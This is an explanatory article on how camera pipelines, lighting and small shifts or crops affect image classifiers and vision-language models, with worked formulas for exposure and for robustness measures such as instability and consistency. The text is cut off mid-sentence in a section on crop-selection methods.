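# Robustness of Image Classifiers to Camera and Lighting Changes

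## How a scene becomes a prediction

An image classifier is a program that labels the object in a photograph. While comparing several phones for *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2021), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues photographed a water bottle twice with a Samsung Galaxy S10. They triggered the shutter by software, a second or two apart, and nobody touched the phone in between. The two pictures look identical, but MobileNetV2, a compact 2018 classifier designed for phones, labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle".

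Cidon and colleagues attribute the difference to random noise that the sensor adds to every photograph. The pixels that differed most lay along edges. MobileNetV2 is old and small, but bigger networks still have the problem. *SNAP* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2025) tested 23 classifiers on studio photographs and found that even the five best gave inconsistent answers on nearly 10% of scenes whose photographs looked essentially the same.

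Noise between two shots is about the smallest change a camera can produce. A different phone, a different lamp or a tighter crop changes far more of the numbers that reach the classifier, even though the object is still a bottle. Here, a *camera change* is any change in lighting, camera, settings, framing or image preparation that leaves the object and its correct label the same. The *camera pipeline* is every step from light entering the lens to the array of numbers a classifier receives. Photographers, phone makers, chip makers and software library developers each control parts of this pipeline, and the developer of a classifier can usually influence only the last few steps.

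### Light, lens and sensor

The process starts with the light on the scene. A bright lamp overhead casts a strong shadow that alters how an object looks, dim light hides detail, and a switch from daylight to artificial light shifts the colours. Outside a studio, often nobody controls these conditions. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, stress that the signal the sensor produces from this light limits every later step. Later processing can only use what the sensor recorded.

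The lens spreads each point of light into a small blot and delivers less light to the corners of the sensor than to the centre. The manufacturer controls both effects through the lens design, and measures the dark corners in the factory so that software can brighten them later. The photographer controls the framing and, on many cameras, the zoom and the aperture, which is the size of the lens opening. According to *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021), most phones at the time had no adjustable aperture. That is changing. The iPhone 18 Pro, which Apple (2026) announced in September, has six small blades that adjust the main lens's aperture automatically or manually.

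The sensor sits behind the lens and is a grid of cells that turn light into electric charge, typically one cell per pixel. Delbracio and colleagues give its size as roughly 5 × 4 mm in a phone and 36 × 24 mm in a dedicated camera with a full-size sensor, which is more than forty times the area. Smaller cells hold less charge before they overflow, and a typical phone sensor of 2021 distinguished 1,024 levels of brightness, while a dedicated camera distinguished between 4,096 and 16,384.

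### Exposure in numbers

Three settings determine how bright a given scene comes out: the shutter time, the f-number of the aperture, and the ISO, which is the amplification of the sensor's signal. As long as nothing overflows,

recorded brightness ∝ shutter time × ISO ÷ (f-number)²

The f-number is squared because the light reaching the sensor depends on the area of the lens opening. The f-number is the focal length of the lens divided by the diameter of its opening, so doubling the f-number halves the diameter and leaves a quarter of the area. Photographers count these changes in *stops*, each a doubling or halving of the exposure. Apple lists apertures of f/1.48, f/1.8, f/2.8 and f/4 for the iPhone 18 Pro. Going from the widest to the narrowest cuts the light by a factor of (4 ÷ 1.48)² ≈ 7.3, a little under three stops.

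To compare whole groups of settings, Kotseruba and Tsotsos use the standard exposure value:

EV = log₂(f-number² ÷ shutter time) − log₂(ISO ÷ 100)

For the same scene, raising the EV by one makes the picture one stop darker. At f/8, 1/60 s and ISO 100, the formula gives log₂(64 × 60) = 11.91. Cutting the shutter time to 1/125 s and raising the ISO to 200 gives log₂(64 × 125) − 1 = 11.97. The second picture is 4% darker because 1/125 s is slightly less than half of 1/60 s.

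| Aperture | Shutter time | ISO | EV | Brightness relative to first row | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f/8 | 1/60 s | 100 | 11.91 | 1.00 | – |
| f/8 | 1/125 s | 200 | 11.97 | 0.96 | less motion blur, more noise |
| f/5.6 | 1/125 s | 100 | 11.94 | 0.98 | less motion blur, shallower focus |
| f/16 | 1/60 s | 400 | 11.91 | 1.00 | deeper focus, more noise |
| f/8 | 1/125 s | 100 | 12.97 | 0.48 | less motion blur, more noise relative to the signal |

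The first four rows are *equivalent settings*, which give equally bright pictures that differ in other ways. A longer shutter time blurs anything that moves, and a wider aperture narrows the range of distances that appear sharp.

The noise takes a little more explaining. Light arrives as separate photons, at random, and a count that averages n photons scatters by about √n. Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues, in *Dirty Pixels* (2021), write the recorded value of a pixel as

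y = α · Poisson(x ÷ α) + Gaussian(0, σ²), limited to the range 0 to 1

where x is the value an ideal sensor would record, the Poisson term is the random photon count, α grows as the light falls and the amplification rises to make up for it, and the Gaussian term is the electronic noise of the sensor. The photon part has variance α · x. Halving the light and doubling the ISO doubles α, so the average brightness stays where it was and the photon noise rises by √2, or about 41%. This is the hidden difference between the first two rows of the table. The limit at 1 matters too: everything brighter comes out as plain white, and no later step can recover how much brighter it was.

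Most people leave these settings to *auto exposure*, in which the camera chooses the shutter time, aperture and ISO. Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined 13 public image collections, many of them standard training material for vision models, and found that 72% of the photographs that still carried the relevant data were taken with auto exposure. In their studio, the camera chose settings near EV 11 at 1,000 lux, about the light of an overcast day, and near EV 5 at 10 lux, about twilight. This hundredfold drop in light is 6.6 stops, and the camera compensated for about six of them. Manufacturers tune auto exposure to produce pictures that people like, and Baek and colleagues warn that those settings may not be the best for a classifier.

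### From sensor readings to a picture

The image signal processor (ISP), a dedicated chip in the camera, converts raw sensor readings into a recognisable photograph in a few milliseconds. The order of its steps differs between designs. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) places noise reduction early, on the raw readings, whereas Delbracio and colleagues place it near the end and note that some chips do it twice.

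*Demosaicing* fills in the missing colours. Each sensor cell sits under a single red, green or blue filter, so it measures one colour and the ISP estimates the other two from neighbouring cells. Two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are therefore interpolated, and each manufacturer has its own method.

*Noise reduction* smooths random speckle. Too little leaves grain, and too much removes fine texture. The right amount depends on the ISO and on the preference of whoever tuned the chip.

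*White balance* removes the tint of the light source. The ISP estimates how strongly the light registers in each colour channel and divides the channel by that estimate. If a grey card under a warm bulb reads 0.8 in red, 0.6 in green and 0.4 in blue, dividing each channel by its reading makes the card neutral. A wrong estimate tints the entire photograph. Most cameras estimate the light automatically from the picture, but the user can pick a preset such as "sunlight" instead.

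*Tone mapping* compresses the sensor's range of 10 to 14 bits into the 8 to 10 bits of a normal image file and usually raises the contrast. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (Buckler, Jayasuriya and Sampson, 2017) reports that most modern ISPs do this locally, with a curve that depends on the surrounding part of the image. The same grey surface can then come out lighter or darker depending on what is next to it.

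Many phones also take a burst of frames for each press of the button, then align and merge them, so a single shutter time no longer describes the picture. Google's HDR+ system merges between two and eight deliberately underexposed frames. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action*, updated in March 2026, describes a more recent step, a zoom of up to 100× in which a generative model on the phone fills in detail that the sensor could not capture. This improves the picture for a human viewer, but a classifier that has to tell two similar species apart would be relying partly on generated detail that may be wrong.

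The manufacturer controls nearly all of this. Two phone makers can buy the same ISP and tune it differently, and Delbracio and colleagues report that manufacturers sell the same camera with more vivid colours in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. Cidon and colleagues knew of no phone that gave developers direct access to its full ISP, and they caution that even a "raw" file may already have passed through part of it.

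The tuning is meant for human viewers and may not suit a program. In an example from Diamond and colleagues, MobileNet-v1, a 2017 network, labelled a conventionally processed low-light photograph of a Samoyed as a Maltese, a much smaller dog. Noise reduction that removes ugly coloured speckle also removes fine colour detail that a classifier could use.

### From file to label

The camera then compresses the picture, typically as a JPEG, which saves space by storing the finest detail less precisely. Some phones use other formats, and the quality setting varies. Before a classifier can use the file, the operating system or a code library has to decode it into pixels, and two decoders can produce slightly different pixels from the same file.

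Resizing and cropping come next, and they are the first steps the developer controls. ResNet-50 is a widely used classifier with about 25.6 million adjustable numbers. For a standard version of it, PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, resizes the image so that its short side measures 232 pixels and crops it to the central 224 × 224. It then scales the values to lie between 0 and 1, subtracts a fixed average from each colour channel and divides the result by a fixed spread. A photograph of 1920 × 1280 pixels shrinks to 348 × 232, and the crop then discards more than a third of its width. Each remaining pixel stands for about 30 original ones. The method of combining those 30, called interpolation, matters because careless shrinking creates false patterns, an effect known as aliasing. PyTorch warns users that models need the right resolution and interpolation and that there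 is no standard way to prepare images.

When a model runs as an online service, the service may handle this step instead of the developer. Anthropic documents that its Claude models shrink large images and then pad them to a multiple of 28 pixels. A scanned page of 1075 × 1520 pixels shrinks to 924 × 1307, then becomes 924 × 1316 after padding. Developers who want to control the resizing have to do it before uploading.

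In the last step, a conventional classifier network computes a score for every possible label and returns the label with the highest score. If the top two labels, such as "bubble" and "water bottle", have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the pixels can change which one it returns. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of test images for which the highest-scoring label is correct. The usual benchmark is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs dating from 2009, whose standard test has 1,000 categories. The ResNet-50 above reaches 80.9% top-1 accuracy on this test, and its five highest-scoring labels include the correct one for 95.4% of the images.

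ResNet-50 and the MobileNets are *convolutional networks*, which slide small filters across the image to detect edges and textures in early layers and larger shapes in later ones. A *vision transformer* first cuts the image into square patches, then repeatedly computes how each patch relates to all the others. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a 224 × 224 image yields 196 patches.

*CLIP-style training* works with either design. It uses pairs of images and captions instead of a fixed list of labels. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*, and another does the same for each caption. Training moves the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. To classify a photograph, the developer writes the candidate labels as text and chooses the one whose embedding is closest to the image's.

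A *vision-language model* (VLM) connects an image network to a language model and answers questions about a picture in text. The image network is often CLIP-style, as in Qwen2-VL, one of 13 VLMs that Kotseruba and Tsotsos tested. A VLM's answer also depends on the question's wording, so a fair test of camera changes has to keep the wording fixed.

### Three kinds of test

Researchers can probe the effect of the pipeline at three distances from the camera, and the results are not interchangeable.

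The easiest method is the *digital perturbation*, a change computed on a stored image, such as added noise or artificial blur. ImageNet-C, a well-known benchmark, consists of ImageNet pictures altered in this way. The experimenter knows exactly what changed and can repeat the change on millions of images. But as Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, altering a finished photograph cannot restore information that was lost when the camera took it. For example, brightening a stored image does not reveal what a longer exposure would have recorded in the shadows.

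A *simulated camera change* also works on stored images but imitates a particular part of the pipeline. Cidon and colleagues could not swap the ISPs of real phones, so they ran the same raw files through the desktop programs Adobe Photoshop and ImageMagick as stand-ins for two ISPs. Diamond and colleagues measured the noise of real phone cameras and added the same kind of noise to clean images. These tests can isolate one step, which is hard to do with a real phone, but their accuracy depends on how closely they imitate the real camera. A related approach renders whole scenes in a 3D simulator, which models how the image forms but still only approximates the light and the sensor.

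*Real captures* are photographs taken with an actual camera. The subject is often itself a picture, because photographing thousands of different objects is slow and expensive. Baek and colleagues used this method, called *recapture*, to build ImageNet-ES, taking 202,000 photographs of 2,000 images on a screen. However, a screen gives off its own light, so a lamp in the room affects it differently from a solid object. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes the successor, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, as more realistic because it uses printed images, which reflect the room's light as most objects do.

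Printing also affects accuracy. Yuan and colleagues printed 20 of the same source images at two sizes and photographed them with the same camera, lens setting and lamps. Under auto exposure, average accuracy across 12 model configurations was 54% with the small prints and 86% with the large ones. An experimenter who used only the small prints might have blamed the lighting for errors that came largely from the printing. Photographing real objects avoids this problem but limits the scale of the test. The SNAP collection covers 100 scenes from ten categories of object, and the real-object trial by Yuan and colleagues used one toy dog, two toy cars and a toy frog.

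## How failures under camera changes are measured

A test of camera changes produces a grid of predicted labels, with a row for each scene and a column for each condition, such as a phone, a lamp or a crop. Researchers reduce this grid to a single number in several ways, each of which discards different information. In the formulas below, y is the correct label of a scene, ŷ(c) is the label the model gives it under condition c, and 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in parentheses is true and 0 otherwise.

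### Accuracy drop

The simplest measure compares two columns of the grid:

accuracy drop = A(reference) − A(changed), where A(c) is the average of 1(ŷ(c) = y) over all scenes

The formula depends only on totals. If the change costs the model some correct answers ("lost") and corrects some wrong ones ("gained"), then

number of scenes × accuracy drop = lost − gained

and a drop of zero means only that the two numbers are equal. Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TIVS*, give a small example. They shuffled the order in which TinyLLaVA, a small VLM, receives the pieces of an image. This is no camera change, but the arithmetic is the same. The model answered 50 of 64 yes-or-no questions correctly before the shuffle and 50 after it, yet four answers had changed, two for the better and two for the worse. On a larger set of 192 questions, three different shuffles lowered accuracy by an average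 of 0.17 percentage points and changed 4.69% of the answers.

When the answer to a yes-or-no question changes, it goes from correct to wrong or from wrong to correct. A classifier with 1,000 labels can also switch from one wrong label to another, such as from "bubble" to "lighter", which doesn't change its accuracy.

The size of a drop in accuracy also depends on details of the test unrelated to the change under study, such as print size and zoom. When Yuan and colleagues zoomed in on their small prints from 28 mm to 70 mm, average accuracy under auto exposure rose from 54% to 61%. Two laboratories that dim their lamps by the same amount can therefore measure quite different drops.

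### Instability

Suppose two phones photograph the same ten scenes, and a classifier is right on six of the pictures from each phone. The accuracy drop between the phones is zero, but how often the classifier's predictions differ between them depends on which six scenes it gets right on each phone.

| Both phones right | Only phone A right | Only phone B right | Neither right | Accuracy of each phone | Instability |
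|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 60% | 0% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 60% | 80% |

The last column is the measure that Cidon and colleagues introduced for their comparison of phones:

instability = share of scenes for which ŷ(i) = y under some condition i and ŷ(j) ≠ y under some other condition j

For two conditions with accuracies a and b, let c be the share of scenes that the model gets right under both. Instability is then a + b − 2c. The overlap c cannot exceed the smaller of a and b, and it cannot fall below a + b − 1, or below zero. Therefore

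|a − b| ≤ instability ≤ the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b

With a = b = 0.6, the bounds are 0% and 80%, as in the table. If the errors on the two phones were independent, instability would be 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%. The upper bound shrinks as accuracy rises. If a model is 95% accurate on each phone's photos, it can be right on one phone and wrong on the other for at most 10% of scenes. Low instability may therefore reflect an accurate model or an easy test more than resistance to camera changes.

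With more than two conditions, instability equals the share of scenes that the model classifies correctly at least once minus the share it classifies correctly every time. Accuracy then constrains instability even less. Cidon and colleagues saved the same raw photographs as JPEGs at three quality settings and measured accuracies of 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5%. These accuracies are compatible with any instability from 0.5% to 100%, and the measured instability was 7.6%.

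Adding a condition can raise instability but never lower it, because each new condition is another chance for a mismatch, so instability measured across five phones is not comparable with instability measured across two.

The measure also leaves out scenes that the model gets wrong under every condition, even if the wrong label keeps changing. Cidon and colleagues exclude these scenes because it is hard to say which of two wrong labels is more wrong. As a result, a model that never recognises anything has an instability of 0%. The measure also depends on which labels are accepted as correct for each scene. Cidon and colleagues checked the answers by hand and accepted both "wine bottle" and "red wine" for a bottle of red wine. A stricter rule would have counted some harmless switches between the two as instability.

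### Consistency and worst-case robustness

Other measures ask only whether the label stayed the same. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, define two of them for small shifts of a crop within a stored image. Writing f(x) for the output on image x, and x + Δ for the same image with the crop moved by Δ:

consistency = average of 1(f(x) = f(x + Δ)) over all images and all allowed shifts

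worst-case robustness = average over all images of the minimum, over all allowed shifts, of 1(f(x) = f(x + Δ))

Consistency describes a shift that happens by chance. Worst-case robustness describes an opponent who tries every allowed shift and needs only one to succeed, which is why Shifman and Weiss call it "adversarial robustness". It can never exceed consistency. (Their text introduces consistency as the probability that the label changes, but their formula and their results count labels that stay the same, so higher is better.)

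The gap between the two figures contains information of its own. For DINOv2, a 2023 image network trained without labels, to which Shifman and Weiss added a simple classifier, one-pixel shifts gave a consistency of 97.60% and a worst-case robustness of 93.45%. A crop can move by one pixel in eight directions, counting diagonals. If each of the eight shifts kept the label 97.6% of the time, independently of the others, the share of images that survived all eight would be

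0.976⁸ ≈ 0.82

or about 82%. The observed 93% is much higher, so the changes must cluster on a few images. Eight shifts at 2.4% each make 0.192 label changes per image on average. Only 6.55% of images had any, so each of those changed its label under roughly three of the eight shifts (0.192 ÷ 0.0655 ≈ 2.9). Most images are safe and a few are fragile in several directions at once.

Without the assumption of independence, a consistency of 97.6% over eight shifts allows a worst-case figure anywhere from 80.8% to 97.6%. The figure is lowest if every fragile image fails under exactly one shift and highest if every fragile image fails under all eight. A worst-case figure means little without the set of changes it covers, because adding changes can lower the figure but never raise it.

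Neither formula uses the correct label, so a program that answers "water bottle" to every photograph scores 100% on both. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) uses a stricter measure, "adversarial accuracy", which is the share of images that the model labels correctly under every shift in the set. One of its baseline models, a vision transformer called XCiT-Small, labeled 82.0% of unshifted test images correctly and 70.9% correctly under every whole-pixel shift. If the set includes the unshifted image, the model's instability over those shifts is at least the difference, 11.1 points.

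Both of Shifman and Weiss's measures compare each changed image with an original. When several phones photograph a real object, no picture is the original, so one phone has to serve as the reference, and the choice of phone affects the result. One way to avoid this choice is to compare every pair of photographs of a scene and report the share of pairs in which the classifier gives both photographs the same label.

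### Answer entropy

A long series of small changes may bring out several different answers from a VLM. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, summarise the spread for each question by its entropy:

H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ

where pₐ is the share of the runs that gave answer a. They applied 27 changes to each image, including shifts, crops, rescaling and overlaid text, so with the original there are 28 answers. If all 28 agree, H is 0, and Rosenfeld and colleagues call the question stable. If one answer differs from the other 27, H is 0.22 bits (using logarithms to base 2). An even split between "yes" and "no" gives 1 bit.

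Unlike instability and worst-case robustness, entropy thus distinguishes a model that gives a single stray answer from one that is close to guessing. But 27 correct answers and one wrong one have the same entropy as 27 identical wrong answers and one correct one. Entropy also depends on what counts as the same answer. "Two", "2" and "There are two." would count as three answers unless they were standardized. Rosenfeld and colleagues limited this problem by using questions with short or fixed answers and removing capital letters, trailing full stops and stray spaces.

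Results across a whole benchmark can be summarised by the share of all answers that changed or by the share of images whose answer changed at least once. These correspond to one minus consistency and one minus worst-case robustness. The two measures can rank the same image changes in opposite orders. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available VLM from 2025, sideways shifts changed 6% of answers and shrinking the image slightly changed 8%. But shifts changed the answer at least once for 17% of images, compared with 8% for shrinking. The test included eight shifts and only one shrinking, so each image had more chances to fail under shifting.

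### Parameter sensitivity

The SNAP benchmark uses a measure of its own. Kotseruba and Tsotsos photographed each scene at hundreds of camera settings, many of them equivalent. They group the photographs of a scene by how many stops brighter or darker they are than the camera's automatic choice. The photographs in a set look almost the same, even though the strength of the lamps can differ. For each set, they compute the coefficient of variation of the model's score, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

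CV = σ ÷ μ

*Parameter sensitivity* is the percentage of sets with a CV above 1.

For a quantity such as a length or a weight, a CV above 1 indicates a very wide spread. For the classification of a single photograph, however, the score can only be 1 (right) or 0 (wrong). If the model is right on a share p of the photographs in a set, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which gives

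CV = √((1 − p) ÷ p)

This exceeds 1 only when 1 − p is greater than p, which means the model is right on fewer than half of the photographs. The following table applies the formula to ten photographs.

| Photographs right, out of 10 | CV | Counts towards parameter sensitivity | Counts towards instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.33 | no | yes |
| 6 | 0.82 | no | yes |
| 5 | 1.00 | no | yes |
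| 4 | 1.22 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 3.00 | yes | yes |
| 0 | undefined (0 ÷ 0) | open | no |

Parameter sensitivity counts a set of ten photographs with one right answer but not a set with nine, although the two are equally inconsistent. The measure therefore mixes sensitivity to camera settings with inaccuracy. For example, a model that gets nine of ten photographs right in every set has a parameter sensitivity of 0%, even though its answers are inconsistent in every set. A model that gets every photograph right in 80% of the sets and four of ten right in the rest has a parameter sensitivity of 20%, even though its answers are inconsistent in far fewer sets and its accuracy is almost the same (88% compared with 90%).

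The published definition leaves open which formula to use for the standard deviation and how to treat sets in which the model gets every photograph wrong. Many statistics programs divide by n − 1 instead of n, which makes σ slightly larger. The only effect is that sets in which exactly half the photographs are right also count. The treatment of all-wrong sets matters more. Their mean is zero, so the CV is undefined. If these sets do not count, parameter sensitivity can never exceed instability. The nearly 10% that Kotseruba and Tsotsos report for the five best classifiers would then be a minimum for the share of sets with mixed answers, which could be considerably higher. If all-wrong sets do count, part of the figure may come from objects that the model never recognises at any setting.

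Kotseruba and Tsotsos also apply the measure to VLMs. Their strict score for a VLM's answer is again either 1 or 0, so the same limit applies. Reporting ordinary accuracy along with the share of sets that have at least one right and one wrong answer would avoid the problem without new photographs.

### Labels and embeddings

All the measures so far look at the final answer. Many applications use the embedding instead, for example to search a collection for similar pictures, and an embedding can move a long way before the label changes. Qiao and colleagues state a condition for yes-or-no answers. Let m be the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no", and let L be the most that this gap can move for each unit of change in the image features. The answer is certain to survive if

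|m| > L × size of the change in the features

A model with a large gap can therefore withstand a large change. The condition explains the behaviour but does not predict it in practice, because Qiao and colleagues do not estimate L.

Almost any change to the image alters its embedding slightly, so a test needs a rule for when a difference matters. Shifman and Weiss use the embedding to find the most similar picture among about 1,300 others of the same class, for instance other golf balls. They count the embedding as stable if the original and shifted images both match the same picture. By this rule, DINOv2's embeddings are consistent under one-pixel shifts 84.77% of the time, compared with 97.60% for its labels. Its worst-case robustness is 62.42% for embeddings and 93.45% for labels.

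Choosing among 1,300 golf balls is a much finer decision than telling a golf ball from a teapot, and two near-identical pictures in the collection can swap places after a tiny movement. A smaller or more varied collection would give a higher figure, so these figures do not show that the embedding is several times as fragile as the label in any absolute sense. A stable nearest picture also does not guarantee a stable label, because the embedding may cross the border between two labels while the nearest picture stays the same.

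The camera can also influence which picture is nearest. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 image networks and found that their embeddings carry traces of how a picture was taken and processed. A simple classifier could use the embeddings of CLIP-style networks to tell which of six JPEG settings an ImageNet picture had, with over 80% accuracy for some networks. In a collection of Flickr photographs, 70% of the ten nearest neighbours in one version of CLIP came from the same type of camera as the query (smartphone or other), compared with 54% in DINOv2. The pictures showed different subjects, so part of this may reflect what people photograph with a phone. To rule that out, Ramos and colleagues ran a separate test in which they hid the central 95% of each picture, and the embeddings still revealed camera properties more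 often than chance.

*Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) suggests that networks pick up JPEG traces because some kinds of object appear more often with certain compression settings in the training pictures, so the settings help a network guess the label. This correlation is weak in both the standard version of ImageNet (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1) and a larger version (0.067). Networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to compression.

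The distance between two embeddings depends on both the object and the camera. So a researcher who compares two phones by searching a collection of photos taken entirely with one of them may find a difference that would disappear in a mixed collection.

### Repeated runs as a baseline

A classifier's answers would sometimes differ between photographs even if nobody changed the camera, as with the two photographs of the water bottle. A test of camera changes therefore also has to measure how often answers differ between photographs taken under the same conditions.

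The baseline needs as many photographs of each scene as the comparison. Suppose sensor noise alone makes a classifier wrong on one in ten photographs of a scene, whichever phone takes them. The classifier will then get one of two photographs right and the other wrong 18% of the time. With five photographs, the chance of a mixed result is 41%, since 1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.41. An experimenter who took one photograph with each of five phones, but used only two shots from one phone as the baseline, would see instability more than double even though the phones are equally good.

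Published baselines for noise are often hard to use. Cidon and colleagues report that instability was much lower within one phone model than between models. But their chart's caption describes repeated photographs of the same object, while the text describes photographs from different angles, so the figure may include the effect of angle as well as noise. Yuan and colleagues took three automatic exposures under each lighting condition, which would make a good baseline, but they average the accuracy over the three. An average of 67% can mean that the classifier is right on two of the three exposures of every scene, or that it is always right on two thirds of the scenes and always wrong on the rest.

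An ordinary classifier running on one computer normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same file, so all of the noise comes from the photographs. A VLM that runs as an online service also adds noise. In *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, Tan (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate street photographs from 0 to 10 on twelve qualities, such as safety and greenery. The model ran at temperature zero, a setting that is supposed to remove randomness. In one batch of requests, repeating an identical request changed a rating by 0.011 points on average. In a later batch, the average change was 0.24 points, and identical requests in the two batches differed by 0.58. If Tan had sent one camera's pictures in the first batch and another's in the second, the difference between batches would have looked like a difference between cameras.

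Tan uses *noise floor* to mean changes in the ratings that occur even when the photograph is the same. Saving a picture at JPEG quality 88 instead of 92, a difference no viewer would notice, changed the ratings by 0.52 points. Asking the twelve questions in a different order had about the same effect. Taking a new photograph of an unchanged street changed the ratings by 0.80 points. Much of that change therefore comes from the scoring rather than the new photograph.

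Subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake, because independent errors add up as squares. In the later batch, a new photograph moved the ratings by 0.84 points and a new question order by 0.59. The part due to the photograph is therefore about

√(0.84² − 0.59²) ≈ 0.60 points

which agrees with Tan's own estimate of about 0.6, obtained by averaging the ratings over several question orders. Rosenfeld and colleagues also switched off random sampling to make their VLMs repeatable. That works for a model on the experimenter's own computer, but Tan's results show that it is no guarantee for an online service, where the only safe check is to send the same file several times in the same batch as the test pictures.

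## Experiments with small shifts and crops of stored images

Shifting a stored image adds no new sensor noise, so if an experimenter moves the pixels sideways and a classifier on the same computer gives a different label, the shift caused the change. These tests are easy to run, and researchers have used them on several generations of models.

### One-pixel changes in older networks

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six convolutional networks of the time on 1,000 random ImageNet pictures. Three came from PyTorch and three from Keras, another software library. The training of such networks includes random crops of each picture, which ought to teach them to ignore small shifts. Azulay and Weiss made pairs of pictures that differed by one pixel, in four ways:

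- **Crop:** cut a random square out of the picture, resize it to 224 × 224 pixels, and make a second version with the square moved one pixel diagonally.
- **Black background:** shrink the picture until its short side measures 100 pixels, place it on a black 224 × 224 square, and move it by one pixel.
- **Filled background:** do the same, but fill the black area with colours blended from the picture.
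- **Rescaling:** leave the small picture in place and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

People cannot see the difference between the two images in a pair, but the networks labeled them differently in up to about 30% of cases. The rate depended heavily on the method.

| Network | Label changed, crop | Label changed, black background |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
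| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |

The often-quoted 30% therefore applies to small pictures in a large empty frame, which cameras rarely produce. The crop test is closer to photography, and the PyTorch networks changed their label about 6% of the time in that test. With 1,000 pictures, the 6% figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way, so the differences among the three PyTorch networks could be due to chance. The gap between the two versions of ResNet-50 is far too large for that. Both versions have the same design, so the gap must come from how their developers trained them or prepared the images.

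Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the top label's probability changed, to check whether predictions changed only because two labels were nearly tied. In the crop test, the probability changed by about 4 percentage points on average in the PyTorch networks, more than near-ties alone would explain.

Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the embedded picture and found that the two newer Keras networks changed their label about 10% of the time near full size and about 30% near 100 pixels. They suspected that the networks had learned to ignore shifts only in pictures resembling the training set. ImageNet photographs of the same kind of object are often framed alike. Almost every Tibetan terrier, for instance, appears in a centred close-up of its face. To test their idea, they compared each test picture with the ten most similar training pictures. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the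 label of the most typical pictures, but for the least typical the rate approached 30%, even in the crop test. An average of 6% can therefore combine a tiny risk for a centred close-up of a dog with a large one for a picture in which the dog is small and off to one side.

In an experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, training on more kinds of shifted pictures reduced changes in the predicted label, but mainly for the kinds of shift and resizing included in the training.

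### Crops that imitate a slight turn of the camera

When a camera turns slightly to the right, a strip of the scene leaves the picture on the left and a new strip enters on the right. Shifman and Weiss imitated this effect to test newer networks. They resized each picture to 256 × 256 pixels and moved a 224 × 224 crop around inside it. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which the main object stayed fully in view wherever the crop lay.

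Results for embeddings and labels differ widely, as they did for DINOv2 in the previous section. Moving the crop by one pixel in the worst direction changed which other picture had the most similar embedding for 38% of images with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP, a CLIP-style network trained on two billion image-caption pairs. It changed the label for only 7% and 15%, respectively. The "approximately 40%" in the paper's abstract is the rate for most similar pictures, which is about three to six times the rate for labels.

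Shifman and Weiss measured DINOv2's accuracy with a trained linear classifier and OpenCLIP's with a vote among the most similar pictures, so part of the gap between 7% and 15% may come from the different methods rather than the networks.

Images were more likely to have at least one harmful shift when larger shifts were allowed, partly because more shifts were possible. A crop can move in 8 ways if the limit is one pixel in each direction, and in 360 ways if the limit is nine. For DINOv2, the chance that a random shift changed the label rose only from 2.4% to 4.1% between these two ranges, but the share of images with at least one harmful shift rose from 7% to 16%. For OpenCLIP, that share rose from 15% to 35%.

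Shifman and Weiss found that huge training sets had not eliminated classifiers' sensitivity to small shifts. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet alone, changed its label under some one-pixel shift for 14% of images, about as often as OpenCLIP. The large version of ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network also trained on ImageNet, did so for 6%, slightly less often than DINOv2.

In one of Shifman and Weiss's examples, again a water bottle, DINOv2's probability for "water bottle" repeatedly rises and falls as the crop slides across the picture. They attribute this to the way a vision transformer cuts the image into patches. *Grid2Matrix* (2026), which tests how well such networks preserve the cells of a grid, supports this explanation. The networks preserved cells inside a single 16-pixel patch better than cells that straddled a boundary between patches. The next section explains the other main cause,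 aliasing.

### Robust Inference by Crop Selection

Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. Instead of classifying the whole picture, their method selects one crop in a way that small shifts seldom affect. For an image of n × n pixels and crops of k × k pixels, it works as follows:

1. Give every possible crop a score, using a fixed formula that depends only on the pixels inside the crop.
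2. Keep only crops that score higher than all eight of their neighbours, and ignore those at the edge of the picture.
3. Choose the crop with the highest score.
4. Run the classifier on this crop alone.

After a one-pixel shift, nearly all the same crops are still available, with the same pixels and therefore the same scores. If the same crop is selected, the classifier receives the same input and must produce the same output.

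The score doesn't have to locate the object. One version multiplies the pixels by fixed random numbers, adds the products and takes the remainder after a division. Another uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which gives higher scores to blobs that stand out from their surroundings.

Shifman and Weiss prove a limit on how often the method can fail. Let m = n − k + 1, the number of crop positions along each side, and let Δ be the largest allowed shift in pixels. If the highest score is equally likely to fall on any crop, then

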